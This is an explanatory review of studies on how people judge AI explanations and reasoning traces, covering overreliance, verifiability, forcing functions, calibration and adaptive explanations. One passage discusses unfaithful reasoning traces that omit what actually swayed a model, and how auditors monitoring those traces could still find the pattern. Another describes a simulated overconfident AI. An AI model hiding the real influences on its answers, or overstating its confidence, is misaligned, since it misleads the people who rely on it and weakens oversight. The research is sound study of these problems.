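In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) tested which flaws readers notice by planting errors in an AI's reasoning. Each of 800 people saw one picture with a short description of a social situation, the AI's reasoning about it, and a verdict that the behaviour was acceptable or unacceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. The rest left out an important step, contradicted itself, or included a made-up detail. The researchers also varied the wording, using "might" and "perhaps" in some versions and "definitely" and "it is evident" in others.

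When an AI's reasoning contained a contradiction, 69 per cent of readers reported an error. The figure was 66 per cent when the reasoning included something made up, but only 39 per cent when it left out a step. Among readers of sound reasoning, 16 per cent also reported an error. People who missed an error trusted the AI almost as much as those who had read sound reasoning.

Missing steps were also the most common flaw when Park and colleagues examined reasoning that six models had produced without planted errors. Omissions matter for faithfulness too, and a hint left out of a trace is even harder to spot than a missing step because the argument may have no visible gap. However, some readers may have noticed a missing step but thought it too obvious to need stating.

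Confident wording made people less likely to report errors. With confident wording, 40.5 per cent reported them, compared with 47.0 per cent with neutral wording and 50.4 per cent with hedged wording. Agreement with the verdict and stated trust barely changed, so a questionnaire about trust would have missed the effect.

Park and colleagues interpret this as reduced scrutiny. But the percentages appear to include people who read sound reasoning, since readers reported errors in about 58 per cent of the flawed versions when these are counted separately. Confident wording may therefore have made people less willing to report an error, whether or not one existed, rather than less able to find one. The effect was largest for missing steps, though, which suggests that confident wording also makes gaps harder to notice.

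### Whether to show the reasoning

Researchers who are wary of showing reasoning traces argue that readers treat them as evidence of the AI's competence. Chen, Gao and Liang urge caution because people defer to the reasoning even when they know something the AI doesn't. Palod and colleagues consider traces dangerous because they look like a human expert's reasoning. Levy and colleagues recommend that people investigate a trace rather than take it at face value.

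Others value traces even if they are incomplete. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that a trace can be very useful for monitoring an AI even if it doesn't perfectly reflect the AI's computation. Cox and colleagues cite an experiment by Pang and colleagues in which people who could inspect and edit a model's reasoning felt more in control and more aware of the model's assumptions. In *LLM4Trust* (2026), 20 volunteers answered questions about how far to trust someone or something, with and without a language model's step-by-step explanations. The explanations improved their accuracy by 29 per cent and their confidence by 25 per cent. The study was small, and the volunteers could have improved simply by following a model that was usually right.

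The two positions partly concern different readers. Suppose that managers' notes sway a tenth of a model's loan recommendations, and that the model's reasoning traces mention the note in 70 per cent of those cases and never mention one that had no influence. An auditor who reads every trace would discover the problem quickly. For a loan officer reading a single trace that doesn't mention a note, the chance that one swayed the recommendation falls from 10 per cent to about 3. If traces mentioned the note in only 25 per cent of those cases, the chance would fall only to about 8 per cent, so the officer would learn very little, though the auditor could still find the pattern.

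A bank could therefore keep raw traces for its auditors without showing them to every officer, if its model exposes them. For the officers, Chen, Gao and Liang suggest studying systems that let people interrupt the reasoning to ask about a fact they know, or that ask them for such facts before recommending anything. They haven't tested either design, and both would require the officer to recognise which facts the AI lacks.

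## When explanations help people catch mistakes

A loan officer who reads an explanation of a model's recommendation usually still can't tell whether the applicant will repay. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that this is why explanations so often fail to improve decisions. According to the paper, an explanation helps someone decide only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer with less effort than solving the problem alone.

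### Answers that are easy to check

Suppose an AI reports that there is a way through a maze. Someone who sees only this answer must either trust it or solve the maze themselves. If the AI also draws its route, they can quickly check whether the line crosses any walls, even in a large maze. Many problems in computer science are also easier to check than to solve. Finding a way to colour a big map with three colours, so that no neighbouring countries match, can take an enormous amount of work, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once.

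Some checks can show that an AI's explanation is wrong without showing that its answer is wrong. If the route an AI draws through a maze crosses a wall, that route is bad, but there may be another way through. A single route also wouldn't show someone which of three exits is nearest. Fok and Weld suggest showing the shortest route to each exit, though the person would still have to trust that each route is the shortest.

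A heatmap on a lung scan gives a doctor much less to check. If it marks something outside the lung, the doctor has good reason to doubt the diagnosis, but if it marks a shadow in the lung, it doesn't show whether the shadow is cancer. The diagnosis may also be right even when the heatmap marks the wrong place, and a doctor who rejects the diagnosis still has to examine the scan from scratch.

Lending is more like the scan than the maze, because an officer can check the explanation's arithmetic (2 × 3 + 5 = 11) but not whether the applicant will repay. Two applicants with identical forms may behave differently, so no explanation could make the prediction certain. The officer can still check the inputs. If the explanation shows a large contribution from savings, he might go back to the form and find that the savings box is empty.

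Verification can be valuable even when the AI is poor. If someone can always tell whether the AI is right, and solves the problem alone when it isn't, then

accuracy = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *h*

where *a* is the AI's accuracy and *h* is the person's. In an example from Fok and Weld, an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time raises a person's accuracy from 80 to 82 per cent. An officer who is right 70 per cent of the time alone would reach 94 per cent with a model that is right 80 per cent of the time. The formula assumes that the AI's mistakes fall on problems no harder for the person than the rest.

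Fok and Weld also argue that for a single decision, verifiability matters more than faithfulness. Someone may guess the answer to a maths problem and find a proof afterwards. The proof doesn't describe how they reached the answer, but a reader can still use it to check the answer. A list of every weight in a large model is perfectly faithful, but it doesn't help anyone check one output. Auditors, who judge the model as a whole, still need faithful explanations.

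To support their theory, Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier experiments. In the five where they judged that the explanation allowed verification, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. None of the other 24 clearly showed such a gain. But Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, so this perfect match is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

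### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, tested a similar idea directly. They propose that people weigh the effort of engaging with a task against what they gain from it. We can write a simple version as a rule for when checking is worthwhile:

chance that the AI is wrong × value of correcting a mistake > cost of checking

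By this rule, people should check more when checking is easier or more is at stake. They should also check less as the AI becomes more accurate, so they may be especially likely to miss a mistake by a very accurate system.

In five experiments with 731 people in total, participants solved mazes with a simulated AI that suggested one of four exits and was right about 80 per cent of the time. Some also saw its route. When the AI was wrong, the route passed through a wall. Four of the experiments measured overreliance:

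| What the researchers varied | Result |
|---|---|
| Size of the maze | A highlighted route reduced overreliance in mazes of 50 × 50 squares, but made no detectable difference in smaller ones |
| Form of the explanation | People overrelied more with written directions ("left, up, right") than with a highlighted route |
| How obvious the mistake was | Nobody accepted a wrong answer when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
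| Payment | People overrelied less when a correct answer earned 50 cents instead of one cent |

The written directions described a route, as the highlighting did, but readers had to match each word to a square, and overreliance was no lower than with no explanation. In the fifth experiment, people gave up more of their pay for explanations in medium mazes than in easy ones, and more for highlighted routes than for written ones. The sums were tiny, since 100 credits were worth at most ten cents.

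The evidence that highlighting helps in the largest mazes is fairly strong, because the benefit appeared again in the payment experiment with new participants. The evidence for the blue route is much weaker, because only 15 people saw it, with about three wrong answers each. A system that can colour a route after it crosses a wall has also detected its own mistake, and could have withdrawn the answer. Explanations of this kind are most useful when people can check something that software can't.

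### Making people think first

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) suggests a different account of overreliance, in which people rarely analyse each explanation and instead form a general impression of how competent the AI is and follow it. Making explanations easier to check might then achieve little, because people wouldn't look at them closely. The paper tests cognitive forcing functions, which are designs that interrupt this habit at the moment of decision.

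In their experiment, 199 people looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates from a list of about ten, and chose a replacement. A simulated AI recognised the right ingredient 75 per cent of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion and explanation appeared immediately. The three forcing designs made people decide before seeing the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to reveal it. These are the results for picking the ingredient:

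| | No AI | Ordinary designs | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right choice, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right choice when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | Not applicable | 64% | 48% |

People who were forced to think overrelied on the AI less, but they still did much worse on its mistakes than people who had no AI. Overall accuracy barely changed. Since the AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, the averages imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72 to 67 per cent. The forcing designs therefore seem to have led people to use less of the AI's good advice. If people behaved the same way whatever the AI's error rate, these designs would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. The three designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first is better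 than waiting or clicking.

Users also rated the forcing designs as more complex, at 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for the ordinary ones. Average trust and preference were slightly lower for the forcing designs, but the differences were statistically significant only among people who enjoy effortful thinking. These people also benefited most from the forcing designs. When the AI was wrong, they made both choices correctly 11 per cent of the time with these designs and 2 per cent with the ordinary ones. Other participants showed no significant improvement on that measure.

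The payment experiment is evidence that people aren't simply following a fixed habit, because a larger reward made them more careful. But the two accounts are hard to separate, since people may develop a habit of not checking because it is tiring and seldom worthwhile. Vasconcelos and colleagues interpret forcing functions as making it harder to rely on the AI. This interpretation fits their theory, but it also shows how flexible the theory is, because almost any design that works could count as a change in effort or benefits.

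### Logic problems and visual puzzles

If verifiability matters, the same kind of explanation should help more on some tasks than on others. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found such a difference in *The Persuasion Paradox*. One experiment used visual puzzles, in which people choose the shape that completes a pattern, and another used written logic problems from the American law school admission test. Each group had 20 people, who answered ten questions with an AI that was right on six.

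| | Right AI answers accepted | AI mistakes corrected | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles, language-model explanation | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Puzzles, probability of each answer | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic, AI's answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic, language-model explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic, expert explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Logic, probability of each answer | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

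On the logic problems, people who read the language model's explanations accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones, so they weren't just becoming more willing to agree. They were also more accurate than the AI alone. This fits the theory, because when an explanation points to a gap in an argument, the reader can look for it in the passage on the screen. A verbal account of a visual pattern is harder to check because the reader has to translate the words back into shapes, as with the written directions through a maze.

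The evidence that explanations hindered people on the visual puzzles is weaker. The first version of the paper concluded that explanations "substantially suppress users' ability to recover from model errors". In a later revision, retitled *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, the differences in error correction between the four groups with AI help are not statistically significant (*p* = .055). Each figure comes from only 80 judgements, so 16.2 per cent is 13 corrected mistakes and 37.5 per cent is 30.

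The groups also saw different puzzles. The answers came from a language model in the explanation group and from a specialised image network in the probability group. The researchers picked ten puzzles for each group so that the AI was right on six. One model's mistakes may have been easier to spot than the other's.

The advantage on logic problems is larger, but the written format may not be the only cause. Cohen and colleagues asked the language model for a sentence or two about every possible answer to a logic problem, but only for the reasons behind its choice on the puzzles. Comparing the options may have helped people, as two-sided arguments seemed to on the science exam. The published test of error correction on the logic problems also has exactly the same figures as the accuracy test, so it is unclear how reliable the difference in error correction is. Bansal and colleagues had earlier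 found no significant gain in accuracy from explanations on problems from the same admission test, so this result needs to be replicated.

Whether someone can verify an explanation also depends on what they know. Bresnick (2026), in *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?*, describes an experiment in which doctors and members of the public diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. When the AI was right, a language model's explanations improved the public's accuracy by 13.4 per cent. When it was wrong, their accuracy fell by 21.1 per cent with explanations and by 14.6 per cent with the AI's answer alone. The explanations often referred to ambiguous features that an untrained person couldn't judge. Doctors were harder to mislead. With explanations, their confidence matched their accuracy better, but they weren't significantly more accurate than with the AI's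 answer alone.

### Sources, contradictions and confidence scores

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) examines two other cues that readers could use, sources and inconsistencies. A source can make an answer easy to verify. Fok and Weld use two examples to show that highlighting text can allow verification in one task but not in another. If an AI answers that Einstein was born in Ulm and shows the sentence from a trusted encyclopaedia, the reader can confirm it in seconds. Highlighted praise in a film review is weaker evidence that the review is positive, because the reviewer may end by calling the film terrible.

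Readers can tell from a contradiction that something is wrong, but not which answer is right. In the experiment by Park and colleagues, most readers reported an error when the AI contradicted itself. Designers can't count on contradictions to expose mistakes, however, because a wrong answer may come with consistent reasoning.

A confidence score can show people which answers to check, though it doesn't help them do the checking. For this to work, the score has to be calibrated, so that answers shown with 80 per cent confidence are right about 80 per cent of the time. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) simulated one AI with calibrated scores and another that was overconfident. The paper's procedure implies that when the overconfident AI showed 90 per cent confidence, it was right only about 77 per cent of the time. A loan officer who skipped his checks at that level would miss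 more than twice as many mistakes as he expected.

The probabilities in the experiments by Cohen and colleagues were not calibrated either. On the visual puzzles, they were raw outputs of the image network, yet the group that saw them corrected the most mistakes. On the logic problems, the language model estimated its own probabilities and often gave wrong answers very high ones. People who saw these probabilities accepted fewer right answers than people who saw only the AI's choice, but they corrected slightly more mistakes and were about as accurate overall.

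Cohen and colleagues also calculated the results if the AI had decided the puzzles on which its top answer led by more than ten percentage points, and people had decided the rest. Accuracy would have been 69.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent for the people who saw the probabilities. The gain would have come from accepting more of the AI's right answers (95.0 per cent), as the combination would have corrected fewer of its mistakes than those people did (31.2 per cent instead of 37.5). The calculation reuses the answers of the same 20 people, so it needs a test with new participants.

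### When caution looks like better judgement

An aid that makes people wary of everything will reduce overreliance, but they will then reject good advice too. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, looked for this problem in an experiment with 400 people. Participants answered logic problems and estimated the number of beans in a jar, then saw a language model's advice and could change their answers. The advice came in its ordinary form or with one of three changes:

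- a disclaimer that reminded people to verify the information;
- red highlighting on words to which the model had assigned a low probability;
- an argument or calculation that stopped short of stating the answer.

The main measure was

appropriate reliance ratio = share of helpful advice followed / share of unhelpful advice followed

A ratio of 1 means that people follow good and bad advice equally often. Only the disclaimer significantly improved the ratio, and only on the logic problems (*p* = .04), where people followed more of the good advice and less of the bad. The researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. With three changes tested on two tasks, the chance of at least one significant result is about one in four even if none of the changes has an effect, assuming the comparisons are independent. Bo and colleagues also warn that users may learn to ignore a disclaimer that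 never changes.

Highlighting and withholding the answer both reduced overreliance on the logic problems, but they did so by making people rely less on the AI in general. People also followed less good advice on that task, though the drop was not statistically significant. On the jar task, people were significantly less likely to move towards good advice at all when the model withheld its final figure, and those who saw highlighting were significantly less likely to adopt good advice almost completely. Neither highlighting nor withholding the answer improved the ratio on either task.

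The ratio can rise just because people become more cautious about all advice. Suppose people follow 80 per cent of good advice and 50 per cent of bad advice, and a warning cuts these figures to 40 and 20 per cent. The ratio rises from 1.6 to 2, but *d*′, which measures how well people tell good advice from bad, falls from 0.84 to 0.59. This doesn't explain the disclaimer's result, because people followed more good advice and less bad advice, but it is a reason to report both rates as well as the ratio.

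### Adjusting explanations to trust

Since some users are too cautious and others too trusting, a single design may help one group and harm the other. Srinivasan and Thomason tried adapting the explanation to the user's current trust. Members of the public answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, with help from a simulated AI. Participants in both groups decided alone, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and decided again. After learning the right answer, they rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

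When doctors initially disagreed with the AI, their trust in it affected whether they accepted its diagnosis. They accepted 26 per cent of its wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. They rejected 68 per cent of its right diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 per cent otherwise. The researchers therefore showed reasons for the AI's answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38 per cent and improved decision accuracy by up to 20 per cent. Forced pauses when trust was high also reduced overreliance, but pauses did not fix the tendency to reject good advice when trust was low.

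These results are promising, but each group had only 30 members of the public or 20 doctors. The method also responds to how much people trust the AI, regardless of whether that trust is justified. If a bank's model were usually wrong, an officer would be right to distrust it, and a system that responded with more arguments supporting the model would make his decisions worse. The experiment relied on immediate feedback and a new trust rating after every case. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from users' behaviour instead, but their estimates were not accurate enough to identify when trust was too low or too high.
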